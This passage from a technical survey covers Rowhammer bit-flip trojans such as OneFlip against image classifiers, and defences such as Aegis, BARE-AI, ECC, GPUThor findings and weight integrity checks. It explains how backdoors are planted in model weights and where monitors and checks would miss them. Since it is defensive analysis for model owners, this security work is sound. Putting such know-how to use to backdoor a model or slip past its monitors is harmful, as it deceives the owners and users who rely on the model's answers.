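Aegis, the defence by Wang and colleagues, lets some pictures bypass the altered weight. It attaches small classifiers to the model's inner layers. If one of these is confident enough about a picture, the model outputs that classifier's answer and skips the remaining layers. Engineers originally developed such early exits to save time and energy on easy pictures.

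Aegis randomly chooses which exits are available for each picture, because if the exits were fixed, an attacker could work out which ones most pictures use and attack the weights there. It also trains the added classifiers on simulated bit flips so that they work better when layers are damaged, but leaves the original model's weights unchanged.

Wang and colleagues tested Aegis with ResNet-32 and VGG-16 networks on four image datasets. Two of the attacks, TBT and ProFlip, implant trojans meant to preserve ordinary accuracy, which makes them more relevant to OneFlip than the attacks in the NeuroPots tests. The third, TA-LBF, makes the model misread one particular picture and needs no trigger. Aegis reduced success rates by a factor of five to ten. ProFlip needed 35 times as many flips to do about as well as before.

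Yan and colleagues later compared Aegis with their own method and with two others, BIN and RA-BNN, which restrict many or all weights to −1 and +1. The results are for ResNet-32 on CIFAR-10:

| Defence | TBT success rate (%) | TA-LBF success rate (%) | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.8 | 100 | 0 |
| ObfusBFA | 8.1 | 1.9 | +0.01 |
| Aegis | 19.9 | 6.3 | −1.26 |
| RA-BNN | 74.5 | 100 | −1.71 |
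| BIN | 94.8 | 100 | −2.26 |

Restricting the weights to two values makes it harder to ruin a model's accuracy, but it did little or nothing against these targeted attacks. Wang and colleagues found that it even helped TBT, reducing the number of bit flips needed from 206 to 50.

OneFlip appeared two years after Aegis, and there is no published test of Aegis against it. In principle Aegis should work well, because OneFlip changes only the final layer and pictures that leave early never reach it. If 30% of pictures reach that layer, the altered weight can affect the answers for at most that 30%. The trigger might still confuse one of the early classifiers, but these contain no altered weight that favours the attacker's class. How well Aegis works in practice depends on how many pictures leave early, and on whether the attacker targets one of the added classifiers instead.

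Aegis is not an alarm. Even when it prevents wrong answers, the altered weight stays in memory and the owner learns nothing about it.

### Watching the activations

A bit flip in an early layer changes the activations there, and the change spreads through the rest of the network. *BARE-AI* (Rahaman, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2026) uses this effect to detect attacks while a model is running. Counters built into the AI chip record statistics for each layer, such as the share of activations near zero and the frequency of extreme values. A small detector, trained on examples from clean and attacked models, then classifies these statistics as normal or abnormal.

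If the system raises an alarm, it identifies the layers that differ most from their usual pattern. It then resets any weights in those layers that are far outside the normal range to the layer's average.

Detection depends on which part of a floating-point weight has changed:

| Flipped bits | Correctly classified (%) | Missed attacks (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Exponent | 95 to 98 | 1 to 2 |
| Sign | 90 to 93 | 5 to 7 |
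| Fraction | 70 to 75 | 15 to 20 |

In a separate test with a single random flip, Rahaman and colleagues report a detection accuracy of 91.3% and a false-alarm rate of 4.2%. That accuracy is hard to reconcile with the figures in the table. A random flip in a 32-bit weight falls in the fraction 72% of the time, so the accuracy should be about 80% based on those figures. Rahaman and colleagues don't explain the difference.

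Even a false-alarm rate of 4.2% would be a problem in everyday use. The published procedure checks every input, so a clean model would set off about 42 false alarms per 1,000 requests.

The detection rate of at least 95% for exponent-bit changes may not apply to OneFlip, even though OneFlip changes an exponent bit. The tests included no trojans, and most of the attacks caused obvious damage. In the main comparison, the attacks cut accuracy from around 80% to between 20 and 50%, which an owner could have noticed without a special chip.

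OneFlip's altered weight is also in the final layer, so for any ordinary picture, the activations in every earlier layer are the same as before the attack. Only one class score changes. In the earlier example it rises by 0.075, which raises the average of ten class scores by 0.0075. Scores often differ by whole points from one picture to the next, so a monitor that tracks such averages would probably miss the change.

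A picture with the trigger produces an unusual activation, which the monitor might detect. But the activation comes from the picture, not the altered weight, so it would be just as unusual in an untouched model. BARE-AI would therefore act as an input filter here. Its repair step might identify a weight of 1.5 as abnormally large, but it checks only layers that the monitor has already flagged.

Rahaman and colleagues estimate that the additional hardware would increase energy use by about 2.5%, chip area by up to 4% and running time by 9 to 12%. With fewer counters, the slowdown falls to about 6% and detection accuracy is 93.6%. The energy, area and running time figures come from a computer-generated chip design and estimates for the processor around it. Rahaman and colleagues measured detection in software on a graphics card, using a larger detector than the one intended for the chip, and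 do not report the smaller detector's accuracy.

### Watching the class scores

The class scores are a better place to look for a change in the final layer. *HammerDodger* (2023) presents a defence that monitors these scores and shuffles parts of the model so that attackers can't rely on a fixed location. Yan and colleagues list its time overhead as only 0.8%. But the defence addresses bit flips that reduce accuracy to the level of random guessing, and it predates OneFlip.

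An owner could learn much more from the scores by running the same few pictures through the model when it loads and again later, then comparing all the scores. On the same hardware and software, a clean model's scores should match except for tiny rounding differences. After the flip in the example, one score would be 0.075 too high and the other nine would be unchanged. The picture would still get the right label, so an accuracy test would not detect the change.

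This test would work only if at least one of the pictures activates the unit whose weight has changed. ResNet-18 has 512 units before its final layer, so the owner would need a set of pictures that together activate all of them. The calculation suggests that OneFlip is easier to detect in a model's behaviour than its tiny accuracy loss implies, but no one appears to have published an experiment using this test on OneFlip.

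## Can the memory hardware prevent or correct the flip?

Memory hardware can often prevent or correct a bit flip, but not reliably enough to be a model owner's only protection. Most modern memory refreshes rows that are at risk of losing bits, and error-correcting memory repairs a single flipped bit when the computer reads it. That repair removes OneFlip's main advantage of needing only one flip. But in 2025 and 2026, researchers overcame error correction on Intel servers and on an NVIDIA graphics card.

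### Refreshing the rows at risk

Rowhammer works only if the attacker disturbs a row enough before the next routine refresh restores its charge. Since DDR4, memory makers have built in a countermeasure called target row refresh, which refreshes a threatened row early. Google's *Supporting Rowhammer research to protect the DRAM ecosystem* explains that counters record how often programs open certain rows. When a count reaches a limit, the hardware refreshes the neighbouring rows before their bits can flip.

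Each bank (an independent section of a memory chip) has thousands of rows, but the counters track only a few at a time. Some chips sample row accesses instead of counting them. Either way, the chip can miss a heavily used row. *GDDRHammer* (Hu, Brown and colleagues) cites an earlier attack that flipped bits on roughly 30% of DDR4 modules despite this defence.

In *Phoenix*, Marazzi, Razavi and colleagues (2026) found considerably fewer gaps in the tracking of DDR5, the newest main memory in common use, than in DDR4's. Their attack, made public in September 2025, still flipped bits on all 15 DDR5 devices they tested. On an ordinary desktop computer with default settings, it gave an unprivileged program full control in as little as 109 seconds. All 15 devices came from SK Hynix, according to SecurityWeek's *Rowhammer Attack Demonstrated Against DDR5*, so the result does not show how well other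 manufacturers' DDR5 resists the attack.

Nobody can update the memory chips in existing computers, and the Phoenix team expects those chips to remain vulnerable for many years. The team recommends refreshing all rows three times as often, which stopped the attack on its test systems, according to the security news site The Hacker News (2025). This needs no new chips, but the extra refreshes slow memory somewhat because it can't serve ordinary requests from a row while refreshing it.

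### How error correction repairs a bit

Error-correcting memory (ECC) doesn't prevent flips, but its check bits let the memory controller find and reverse them. *ECC.fail* (Kamadan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a common server arrangement for DDR4 in which every 64 bits of data have 8 check bits. The controller calculates the check bits when it writes the data and tests them when it reads the data back.

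The textbook version assigns the 64 data bits and seven of the eight check bits to positions 1 to 71. Every position number is a sum of some of the values 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64, and each of these values has its own check bit. The check bit for 4, for example, covers every position whose sum includes 4, such as 6 (4 + 2) and 37 (32 + 4 + 1). The controller sets this check bit so that the positions it covers contain an even number of 1s. It sets the eighth check bit so that the whole word contains an even number of 1s.

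If the bit at position 37 flips, the checks for 32, 4 and 1 fail, because each now covers an odd number of 1s. The failed values add up to 37, so the controller knows which bit to flip back. With more flips, the sum no longer gives the right position:

| Flipped positions | Failed checks | Sum | Check on the whole word | What the controller does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 37 | 1, 4, 32 | 37 | Fails | Repairs bit 37 |
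| 37 and 50 | 1, 2, 4, 16 | 23 | Passes | Reports an error it can't repair |
| 37, 50 and 6 | 1, 16 | 17 | Fails | Changes bit 17, which was correct |
| 37, 50 and 70 | 1, 16, 64 | 81 | Fails | Reports an error, as there is no position 81 |

Two flips leave the total number of 1s even, so the check on the whole word passes while others fail. The controller can detect that two bits have changed but can't locate them. Three flips make the total odd, as one flip does, and can produce the same check results as a single flip somewhere else. In the third row, the controller's attempted correction leaves four wrong bits, and the program that reads them gets no warning.

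### Why one flip is no longer enough

A 64-bit word holds two full-precision weights. If a OneFlip attacker flips the intended bit in one of them, the memory controller corrects it on the next read and the model receives the original weight. The trojan never takes effect, and the machine may record a corrected error.

A second flip in the same word does not help the attacker. Kamadan and colleagues note that Intel servers crash when they detect an error they can't correct. When the model restarts, it loads its original weights from disk. With three flips, the attacker needs the controller to make the wrong repair, which leaves four wrong bits in the word instead of the one the attacker wanted. The other three may fall in the same weight, in the neighbouring weight or among the check bits. If one of them is a high exponent bit, it can ruin the model.

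Weak cells also seldom lie so close together. If one cell in 2,000 is weak, as in the earlier calculation, and weak cells are randomly distributed, about one word in 29 would contain exactly one weak cell, one in 1,600 would contain two, and one in 140,000 would contain three or more. An attacker who can choose among many weights for a single flip would have very few places to attack if several flips had to occur in the same word.

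### Defeats on servers

These calculations assume the textbook code and randomly scattered flips, but real hardware can be weaker. In 2018, *ECCploit*, from the VUSec security group at Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam, showed that an attacker could reliably flip bits in the error-correcting memory of DDR3 servers, which lacked target row refresh.

Kamadan and colleagues extended the result to DDR4 in 2025. They tested 30 server memory modules that Hynix made between 2017 and 2022. Laboratory equipment produced flips in all 30, and 24 were also vulnerable in a server with error correction switched off. They then attacked Intel servers with error correction on and default settings. They needed about two and a half hours to produce flips that programs could see without crashing the machine. They used these flips to alter a stored cryptographic key, so the server accepted messages the key's real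 owner had not signed.

Two flips, which the textbook code would always detect, are often enough to make the controller on these servers repair the wrong bit. This is probably because Intel's code can also repair the failure of a whole memory chip, so it treats some groups of flips as repairable. An owner can't assume that every machine sold with error correction will detect two flips.

The demonstration covered two generations of Intel server processors, Skylake and Cascade Lake, with Hynix memory. Kamadan and colleagues left other manufacturers and AMD processors to future work. The altered data did not include model weights. The attack also needed more than one flip, so OneFlip's single flip would still have failed on these servers.

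### From GPUHammer to GPUThor

Many workstation graphics cards use GDDR6 memory. *GPUHammer* produced eight flips on one such card, NVIDIA's RTX A6000. All were single-bit errors, which error correction repairs. The experiment damaged models with 16-bit weights but failed on 32-bit versions, because none of the flips hit their weights' top exponent bit. According to *GPUHammer*, a longer search should find flips in that bit.

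NVIDIA responded in July 2025 by urging customers to enable system-level ECC. It added that the risk varied with the memory device, platform, design and settings (The Hacker News, 2025).

Three further attacks, GDDRHammer, GeForge and GPUBreach, appeared in April 2026. Each lets an ordinary program on the graphics card take control of the whole computer. Hu and colleagues tested GDDRHammer on 25 cards from two NVIDIA generations and found that nearly all the RTX A6000s were vulnerable. Schneier's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026) reports that GeForge produced 1,171 bit flips on an RTX 3060, a consumer card.

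GDDRHammer and GeForge work only if the IOMMU is off. The IOMMU is hardware that limits which parts of main memory a device such as a graphics card can reach, and Schneier says it is off by default. *GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that took control with the IOMMU on. The attack also altered one instruction in an NVIDIA library that models use for their calculations, and accuracy fell from as much as 80% to zero. The weights were intact, so checking them alone would not have revealed the attack.

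Error correction still stopped all four of these attacks. The University of Toronto team behind GPUHammer and GPUBreach then developed GPUThor, which produces far more flips. *GPUThor* compares the five attacks as follows:

| Attack | Published | Cards with bit flips | Flips per gigabyte | With error correction on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer | 2025 | RTX A6000 | 16 | Stopped |
| GeForge | April 2026 | RTX 3060, RTX A6000 | 18 | Stopped |
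| GPUBreach | April 2026 | RTX A6000 | 45 | Stopped |
| GDDRHammer | April 2026 | RTX A6000 | 758 | Stopped |
| GPUThor | August 2026 | RTX A4000, A4500, A5000, A6000 | 72,768 to 377,552 | Succeeded on the A6000 |

The flip counts come from tests with error correction off, and those for the first four attacks are for the A6000. Hu and colleagues report a higher figure for their own attack, around 2,000 flips per gigabyte of hammered memory, but GPUThor's lowest count is still more than 30 times that.

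### What GPUThor did to error correction

The GPUThor paper demonstrates a takeover despite error correction on only one of the four cards, the A6000, although The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* describes one on all four. The other three cards belonged to a cloud provider that didn't let customers enable error correction, so the team could only infer what would have happened from the pattern of flips.

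That pattern shows that error correction can still fix most flips. Hammering four banks on each card produced about 189,000 flips in total. *GPUThor* assumes that the cards protect each 16-byte block separately. On that assumption, 387 blocks contained two flips and two blocks contained three, while about 99.6% of the flips were alone in their block and therefore correctable. The block size is uncertain because the earlier analysis it comes from pairs each block with eight check bits, slightly too few for a code that detects every double flip in 128 bits of data.

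The test on the A6000 does not depend on this assumption. *GPUThor* reports that, even with error correction on, about once an hour the card had an error it could detect but not correct. The Hacker News' *New GPUThor Rowhammer Defeats ECC on NVIDIA RTX A6000* (2026) gives a lower rate of 11 such errors in a day from one bank, or about one every two hours. In the same test, error correction silently miscorrected one group of flips.

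Each detected error stops every program on the card until someone resets the card. The card also permanently retires the affected row, and after nine such errors in one bank it reports itself as defective. An attacker could therefore keep a shared card out of service. Detection also doesn't fully protect the data, because the card keeps running for about 10 milliseconds after it finds the error. The Toronto team showed that this was long enough for an attacker to use corrupted data to take over the computer.

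An attacker trying to implant a trojan in a model's weights gains little from a detected error, because it ends the model's program. A silent wrong repair could leave altered weights in use, but the one in the test occurred wherever the weak cells happened to be and would have changed several bits. Error correction therefore remains a serious obstacle to OneFlip. An attacker who takes over the whole computer can avoid this obstacle by overwriting the weights without a memory fault.

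### Workstation cards and data-centre cards

Many of the largest AI models run on data-centre processors such as NVIDIA's A100 and H100, which use high-bandwidth memory (HBM). No published attack has flipped bits in HBM on a working graphics processor. *GPUHammer* found no bit flips on an A100. The Next Web reports that NVIDIA tried GPUThor's method and saw no flips on cards with GDDR6X or HBM2e, the A100's type of memory. It also reports that the researchers found none on HBM or GDDR7. Tom's Hardware reports that cards with GDDR6X and GDDR7 withstood the April attacks.

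This is encouraging, but it doesn't prove that HBM is immune. *GPUHammer* cites laboratory tests in which an earlier version, HBM2, began to fail after about 20,000 accesses to a row. HBM2e, HBM3 and GDDR7 also have error correction inside the memory, which can hide single flips. According to *GPUHammer*'s website, the H100 and the RTX 5090, which uses GDDR7, are not currently affected, but a future attack that flips several bits at once might get past this protection.

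The Next Web cites BleepingComputer as reporting that, according to the GPUThor researchers, a takeover could still work on the A100. The claim is unresolved and seems to concern how the card handles errors, since the researchers found no flips in its type of memory.

A card's memory type is a better guide to its vulnerability than its product name. OSG (2026), a consortium that shares computers among researchers, points out in a security notice that machines in its pool have included NVIDIA's A10, a data-centre card with GDDR6. NVIDIA has not confirmed that the A10 is vulnerable. Having GDDR6 does not prove that a card is vulnerable, because *GPUHammer* found no flips on an RTX 3080 laptop card that also uses it.

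### The cost of switching it on

Servers keep check bits on extra memory chips and read them alongside the data, so error correction takes little time. GDDR6 cards lack these extra chips, so they keep the check bits in ordinary memory, which takes up space and requires additional reads.

*GPUHammer* measured how error correction affects an A6000. Machine-learning programs ran 3 to 10% slower, and memory bandwidth fell by up to 12%. The card stores 2 bytes of check bits for every 32 bytes of data, which takes up about 6% of its memory, or 3 of its 48 gigabytes.

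This overhead is small compared with the risk on a shared card, but many owners avoid it. Hu and colleagues state that graphics cards with GDDR6 leave error correction off by default. Lin and colleagues found two cloud providers that rented out A6000 and A4000 cards with it off. Customers can't always switch it on, as the Toronto team discovered with its rented cards. Many of these cards would therefore not correct even a single flipped bit.

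### Counting every row

A more thorough defence would prevent the flips. Per-row activation counting gives every row its own counter, so it doesn't miss heavily used rows, as target row refresh can. When a count gets too high, the memory alerts the rest of the system, which then gives the memory time to refresh the neighbouring rows. Google helped define the method with JEDEC, which sets computer memory standards, and calls it a reliable way to address Rowhammer. Marazzi and colleagues consider this kind of defence "mandatory" for future devices.

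The standard is complete, but computers with it are not yet in general use. Google says that current DDR5 systems lack it and that upcoming versions of DDR5 and LPDDR6, a type of memory for phones and laptops, will support it. The Next Web's August 2026 article on GPUThor describes the standard as something for future products in graphics memory.

Refresh management, an earlier measure, counts the accesses to each bank, rather than each row, and gives the memory extra time for refreshes when a bank is busy. It is already in the standards for DDR5, GDDR6 and HBM3, but Hu and colleagues cite research showing that the memory controllers of processors with DDR5 don't use it. A buyer would therefore need to check whether a particular machine has the feature switched on, even if its memory follows one of these standards.

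### Watching for errors and separating workloads

NVIDIA changed its advice after GPUThor. Its notice of August 2026 still recommends error correction on every card that supports it, but OSG's summary stresses that owners should not treat this as a complete solution. They should also:

- switch on the IOMMU and verify that it restricts the card's access to main memory;
- monitor corrected and uncorrected errors, unexpected resets and retired rows;
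- review which users and programs share a card;
- use data-centre products where they need greater assurance.

A new driver does not remove the fault. NVIDIA says that a properly configured IOMMU can block or greatly limit access from the graphics card to the rest of the computer. But Lin and colleagues' attack succeeded with the IOMMU on, which is hard to reconcile with NVIDIA's claim unless "properly configured" means more than switching it on. Keeping the IOMMU on is still worthwhile because it stops GDDRHammer and GeForge, but owners have little reason to rely on it against GPUBreach or GPUThor.

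Error counts can reveal an attack even when the hardware corrects the flips. An attacker must first find weak cells, and every flip corrected during this search adds to the count. Kamadan and colleagues say their server attack left records of corrected errors in the system logs, where an administrator could have seen them. They recommend more detailed logging and a lower threshold for reporting errors. A single corrected error may have an innocent cause, such as a cosmic ray, but the GPUThor team advises owners to treat a sudden rise as an attack in progress.

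The most direct precaution is to keep untrusted programs off the machine. GPUThor advises against sharing a physical graphics card between customers who don't trust each other. A card with only one user can still be at risk if that user runs someone else's code, such as a downloaded package.

Where customers must share hardware, software can keep their data in separate areas of memory. Kamadan and colleagues list designs that separate virtual machines, individual programs or even single rows, so that no victim's data sits beside the rows an attacker uses heavily. Unlike new memory chips, these designs can protect machines already in service. However, one design they describe, SoftTRR, refreshes only the tables the operating system uses to manage memory, so it would not protect a model's weights.

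NVIDIA's Multi-Instance GPU feature also divides a card's memory between users. *GPUHammer* says this keeps their data in separate memory banks, which prevents one user from flipping another's bits with the paper's attack. NVIDIA offers the feature mainly on data-centre cards, so it provides little protection for the workstation cards in these experiments.

### Encryption and confidential computing

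Encrypting memory keeps its contents secret but doesn't by itself detect changes to them. Some encryption methods combine the data with a secret sequence of bits, so flipping a bit of an encrypted weight flips the same bit of the decrypted weight.

Other methods encrypt blocks of 16 bytes, enough for four full-precision weights. Flipping one encrypted bit then makes all four weights effectively random after decryption. An attacker could no longer make a precise change, such as raising a weight from 0.75 to 1.5, but the model might well break. A random 32-bit number has an even chance of a 1 in its top exponent bit, which makes its magnitude at least 2 and usually enormous. The chance that all four weights avoid this is one in 16. Neither kind of encryption detects the change. Google concludes that memory encryption "offers no valuable defense against Rowhammer" without cryptographic integrity,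 a keyed check that detects alterations.

Some memory controllers also scramble data to avoid long runs of identical bits, which can cause electrical problems. This scrambling is not encryption either. Kamadan and colleagues found that Intel servers used the same scrambling pattern after every restart and on different machines.

Confidential computing protects a customer's program and data from other software on the machine, including the cloud provider's. NVIDIA's version assigns one or more whole graphics processors to a single protected virtual machine. *GPUHammer* notes that another customer's data then can't share a memory bank with the victim's, and this separation prevents the kind of attack the paper demonstrated. The separation does not protect against a malicious program inside the same virtual machine, and *GPUHammer* did not test it against other forms of Rowhammer.

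Confidential computing systems can also give a customer signed evidence of which software started on a machine, but OneFlip changes a weight after the software has loaded. Detecting that change requires checking the integrity of memory while the software runs, which only some products do.

CSI:Rowhammer, a memory design that Kamadan and colleagues describe, replaces the usual error-correcting code with a cryptographic hash, a short value calculated from the data that almost any alteration would change. The design is meant to correct every single-bit error and detect any larger number of flips with high probability, so three flips would no longer be likely to pass as one. It requires new hardware, so it can't protect the computers already running models.

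## How can a running system check that its weights are unchanged?

A system can calculate a short reference value from the weights when it loads a model, then recalculate it later and compare the two. Even the simplest methods are certain to catch a single flipped bit, so OneFlip's change is easy to find in the stored weights even though it hardly shows in the model's behaviour. Checking often enough is harder, as is protecting the reference value and the checking program. Researchers have built several such systems for neural networks, including RADAR, HASHTAG, BitShield and SANAI, but tested them on attacks other than OneFlip.

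### The copy in memory

Many developers sign their model files so that a recipient can confirm that a file came from the developer and that nobody has altered it since. A server can verify the signature when it starts, copy the weights into memory and begin answering requests. After that, the signature gives no protection against OneFlip, which changes only the copy in memory.

The check therefore has to read the weights from the memory the model is using. For a model on a separate graphics card, it must read the card's memory, because main memory may still hold an intact copy. The check should also cover every other number the model relies on, including the few high-precision values in a quantized model, which *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters* identifies as the model's most fragile part.

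### What each kind of check can catch

The simplest method is a parity check, also used in error-correcting memory, which records whether the number of 1 bits in the weights is odd or even. It detects any single bit flip but misses any even number of flips.

The system can compute a checksum by treating each 32-bit weight as a whole number, adding up all the weights and keeping the last 32 binary digits of the sum. For example, the bits that encode a weight of 0.75 represent 1,061,158,912 when read as a whole number, and those that encode 1.5 represent 1,069,547,520. The single bit flip that turns 0.75 into 1.5 therefore changes the checksum by 8,388,608, or 2²³. Any other single flip also changes the checksum by a power of two, so the system can detect every single flip. Two flips can go undetected if one adds what the other subtracts. Adding the weights as floating-point numbers is less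 reliable, because the computer rounds each intermediate result and may lose a small change.

A cyclic redundancy check (CRC) treats the data as one long binary number, divides it by a fixed number using arithmetic without carrying, and keeps the remainder. Standard versions detect any one-bit change, and any two-bit change in blocks up to a certain length.

None of these methods uses a secret key, so an attacker who can change several bits can work out which extra changes would keep the result the same. A keyed hash prevents this by combining the weights with a secret key to produce a short value, often 256 bits long. An attacker without the key can't predict how a change will affect that value, and the chance that an altered model will produce the original value by coincidence is negligible.

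One parity bit detects a single flipped bit as reliably as a cryptographic hash does. Stronger methods matter because an attacker who knows about the check might flip more bits, and one who can overwrite memory directly, as in Eclypsium's demonstration, can change any number of them.

### Protecting the reference value and the program

An attacker can also try to change the reference value. If a checksum sits in ordinary memory, an attacker who has changed a weight from 0.75 to 1.5 could hide the change by adding 2²³ to the stored checksum. This takes only one more bit flip if the matching bit of the checksum is 0, but the attacker would need suitable weak memory cells in two exact places. With a hash, the attacker would have to change about half the bits of the reference value.

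*RADAR* (Li, Rakin and colleagues, 2021) and *HASHTAG* (Javaheripi and Koushanfar, 2021) both assume that the reference values are in SRAM on the processor chip. SRAM holds each bit in a small circuit instead of as charge in a capacitor, so Rowhammer does not affect it. *HASHTAG* adds that its reference values would be hard to hit even in ordinary memory, because they take up less than 5 kilobytes.

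The checking program is also in memory, where bit flips can corrupt it. In *BITSHIELD*, Chen, Yuan and colleagues (2025) took 13 models compiled into standalone programs and flipped each bit of their code in turn. On average, 2.9% of the bits could each reduce a model to random guessing. A flip can also disable a defence. In one of their examples, it turns an ordinary instruction into one that ends a function early, so the program never reaches a check later in that function.

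The BitShield defence calculates a checksum of the program code before each layer runs and stops the program if the result is wrong. It also uses the checksum as a key to decode some numbers that another part of the defence needs. If an attacker changes the code and skips the check, those numbers come out wrong and should set off an alarm. More simply, owners of ordinary systems could have the checking program report regularly to a second machine, which would raise an alarm if a report didn't arrive.

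### Checking fewer bits or fewer layers

RADAR and HASHTAG both save time and storage by leaving something out, and either shortcut could miss OneFlip.

RADAR divides each layer's 8-bit weights into groups and calculates a total for each group, using a secret key to determine which weights to add and which to subtract. Groups have 8 weights in the small ResNet-20 and 512 in ResNet-18. Each group's weights come from scattered places in the layer, which makes it harder for an attacker to find flips that cancel out. RADAR recalculates the totals as the processor fetches the weights from memory, so it checks the data the model is about to use.

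RADAR stores only two bits of each total. Flipping the top bit of an 8-bit weight changes the total by 128, which always alters at least one of the stored bits. RADAR is meant to stop the accuracy attack by Rakin and colleagues, which flips mostly top bits. When Li, Rakin and colleagues flipped ten bits at a time in ResNet-18, RADAR caught 9.6 of them on average. Flipping the next bit down changes the total by 64, which alters the stored bits only about half the time. Storing a third bit solves that problem, but RADAR still often misses flips in the lower bits.

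The same shortcut would fail on full-precision weights, because OneFlip changes a lower exponent bit, not the top bit of the 32. A two-bit reference value of the same design would detect the change from 0.75 to 1.5 only about once in 256 attempts. Storing the full 32-bit total for each group would detect it every time and, with 512 weights to a group, would take up about 0.2% as much space as the weights.

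HASHTAG reads every bit of the layers it checks but skips most layers. It stores one 8-bit hash value for each chosen layer, along with a table that lists the numbers from 0 to 255 in random order. It goes through the layer's weights byte by byte, in a secret order, and keeps a running value. At each step it combines the running value with the next byte and looks up the result in the table:

new value = table[old value XOR next byte]

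XOR compares two numbers bit by bit and gives a 1 wherever they differ. Both XOR and the table lookup are reversible, so two different running values stay different as long as the bytes that follow are the same. Changing exactly one byte therefore always changes the final value. If two or more bytes change, the final value stays the same about once in 256 times. Javaheripi and Koushanfar tested only quantized models, but the guarantee should also hold for 32-bit weights, because a single flip still changes only one byte.

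HASHTAG checks only the layers where changing the sign of a weight would most increase the model's errors. It detected all 50 attacks on each of six models by checking between one and five layers. However, those attacks needed between 3 and 90 flips on average, and HASHTAG had to catch only one flip per attack. OneFlip flips a single bit, so HASHTAG would have to catch that exact flip. To catch every flip in ResNet-18, HASHTAG had to check seven of the 21 layers instead of two. It might also skip the final layer, where OneFlip flips its bit, because OneFlip uses weights that matter little on ordinary pictures.

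An owner could avoid this risk by checking every layer. HASHTAG needs 257 bytes per layer, or about 5.4 kilobytes for all of ResNet-18. Checking every layer would also take longer. The hash processes one byte at a time, and each step depends on the previous one, so it suits small models better than those with hundreds of megabytes of weights.

### Check bits inside the weights

*SANAI* avoids separate storage by storing the check bits in the weights themselves. It describes a small circuit for AI chips that works on blocks of 16 eight-bit weights. An error-correcting code covers the top seven bits of every weight, and its 14 check bits replace the lowest bit in 14 of the weights. This changes a weight by at most one step, which hardly affects the model's answers. A secret key scrambles the check bits.

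The circuit checks each block as it moves from the weight memory to the units that do the calculations. In tests of a computer-generated chip design, it detected every single-bit flip, including flips of the sign bit. It added 0.41% to the area of a small AI processor and caused no delay. A conventional checker with separate check bits would need 1.22 megabytes of extra memory for ResNet-18. The circuit has to be built into the chip, so it can't protect existing hardware.

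The circuit detects errors, and software corrects them. The software version of SANAI can correct errors in the layers it protects, but it runs out of room for check bits once it covers about 48% of a model, unless it also stores some check bits in the protected layers. It therefore prioritizes the most sensitive layers.

One of SANAI's tests used an attack fairly similar to OneFlip. T-BFA, which makes a model confuse one class with another, placed 97% of its flips in the final layer, which SANAI protected. The attack's success rate fell from 93–98% to 0–8%. But T-BFA has no trigger, and the experiments covered only 8-bit and 6-bit weights. Full-precision weights might suit SANAI even better, because their lowest fraction bits have almost no effect on a model's answers and could hold many more check bits.

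### Checking each answer instead of the weights

BitShield is the only one of the four designed for full-precision models, but it has no reference value for the weights. For every input, it calculates the gradient for the final layer's weights, which measures how strongly each weight affects the distance between the model's answer and an even guess among all classes. It adds up the sizes of these gradients and raises an alarm if the total falls outside the range recorded on the training data by more than a set margin.

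Chen and colleagues tested BitShield on three network designs and four image datasets, using simulated Rowhammer flips. It stopped 92.5% of attacks on the weights, even though the attackers knew how it worked and tried to avoid detection. It also stopped every attack on the program code. With the recommended margin, it raised no false alarms on ordinary test images in the two models they examined.

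These results don't show whether BitShield would stop OneFlip, because an attack counted as successful only if it cut accuracy by at least 3%. OneFlip cuts accuracy by far less, so it would have counted as a failure even with no defence.

The mathematics suggests that BitShield would not notice the altered weight on ordinary pictures. For a standard final layer, the total that it checks is

total = (sum of |class probability − 1/number of classes|) × (sum of |activations|)

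In a model with ten classes, the first factor is about 1.8 for any confident answer, whichever class it favours. The second factor doesn't depend on the altered weight, because the activations come from earlier layers. An ordinary picture therefore gives almost the same total as before the attack. A picture with the trigger produces one unusually strong activation, which might push the total out of range, depending on the sum of the other activations.

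The four systems compare as follows:

| System | Weights in the tests | What it stores | When it checks | Slowdown | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RADAR | 8-bit | 2 bits per group of weights | As the processor fetches the weights | 1.8 to 5.3% | Caught 9.6 of 10 flips in ResNet-18 |
| HASHTAG | Quantized | A hash value and a table per chosen layer | During each inference | Under 1% | Caught every attack with 1 to 5 layers |
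| BitShield | 32-bit | A normal range for the gradient, and a checksum of the code | During each inference | 2.5% on average, 8.2% at most | Stopped 92.5% of attacks on weights |
| SANAI's circuit | 8-bit | 14 check bits inside every 16 weights | As the weights reach the calculating units | None | Caught every single flip |

The slowdowns are not directly comparable. Javaheripi and Koushanfar report that HASHTAG runs at least 175 times as fast as RADAR, but they measured HASHTAG on a real chip, with fewer layers checked, and took RADAR's figures from a simulation. In the RADAR simulation, a CRC took about five times as long as RADAR's own check.

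None of the main experiments on these checks included a one-bit trojan. This matters less for an exact check than for a monitor of the model's behaviour, because a checksum depends only on the stored bits, whatever the attacker's purpose in flipping one. It remains unclear whether the check covers the right weights and runs in time.

### How often to check

Li and colleagues argue that integrity checks, like repeated scans for trojans, leave gaps if run occasionally and add high overhead if run frequently. They don't measure this overhead, but a rough calculation gives an idea of its size.

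Suppose a classifier answers 100 requests a second and the system checks its weights once a minute. A bit that flips at a random moment goes undetected for 30 seconds on average, during which the model gives about 3,000 answers, or almost 6,000 in the worst case. Nearly all of these answers would be the same without the attack, because only pictures with the trigger get the attacker's answer.

How much the gap between checks matters depends on how the attacker delivers the trigger. Someone who can upload pictures to an online service needs the altered weight to last only a moment, so a check once a minute would probably come too late. A patch on a road sign works only if a car passes while the altered weight is in use. If the car's computer checked its weights every minute and restored any that had changed, the attacker would have to flip the bit less than a minute before the car reached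 the sign.

Take ViT-B-16, the ImageNet model that Li and colleagues attacked. Its weights occupy roughly 346 megabytes. The final layer has 768,000 of them, which take up about 3 megabytes. Assume that one processor core can read and check 10 gigabytes a second, which is plausible for a simple checksum. The table shows the cost of different schedules at 100 requests a second:

| What the system checks | How often | Data read per second | Share of one core | Average number of answers before detection |
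|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole model | Every minute | 5.8 MB | 0.06% | 3,000 |
| Whole model | Every second | 346 MB | 3.5% | 50 |
| Final layer | Every second | 3.1 MB | 0.03% | 50 |
| Final layer | Before every answer | 307 MB | 3.1% | At most 1 |

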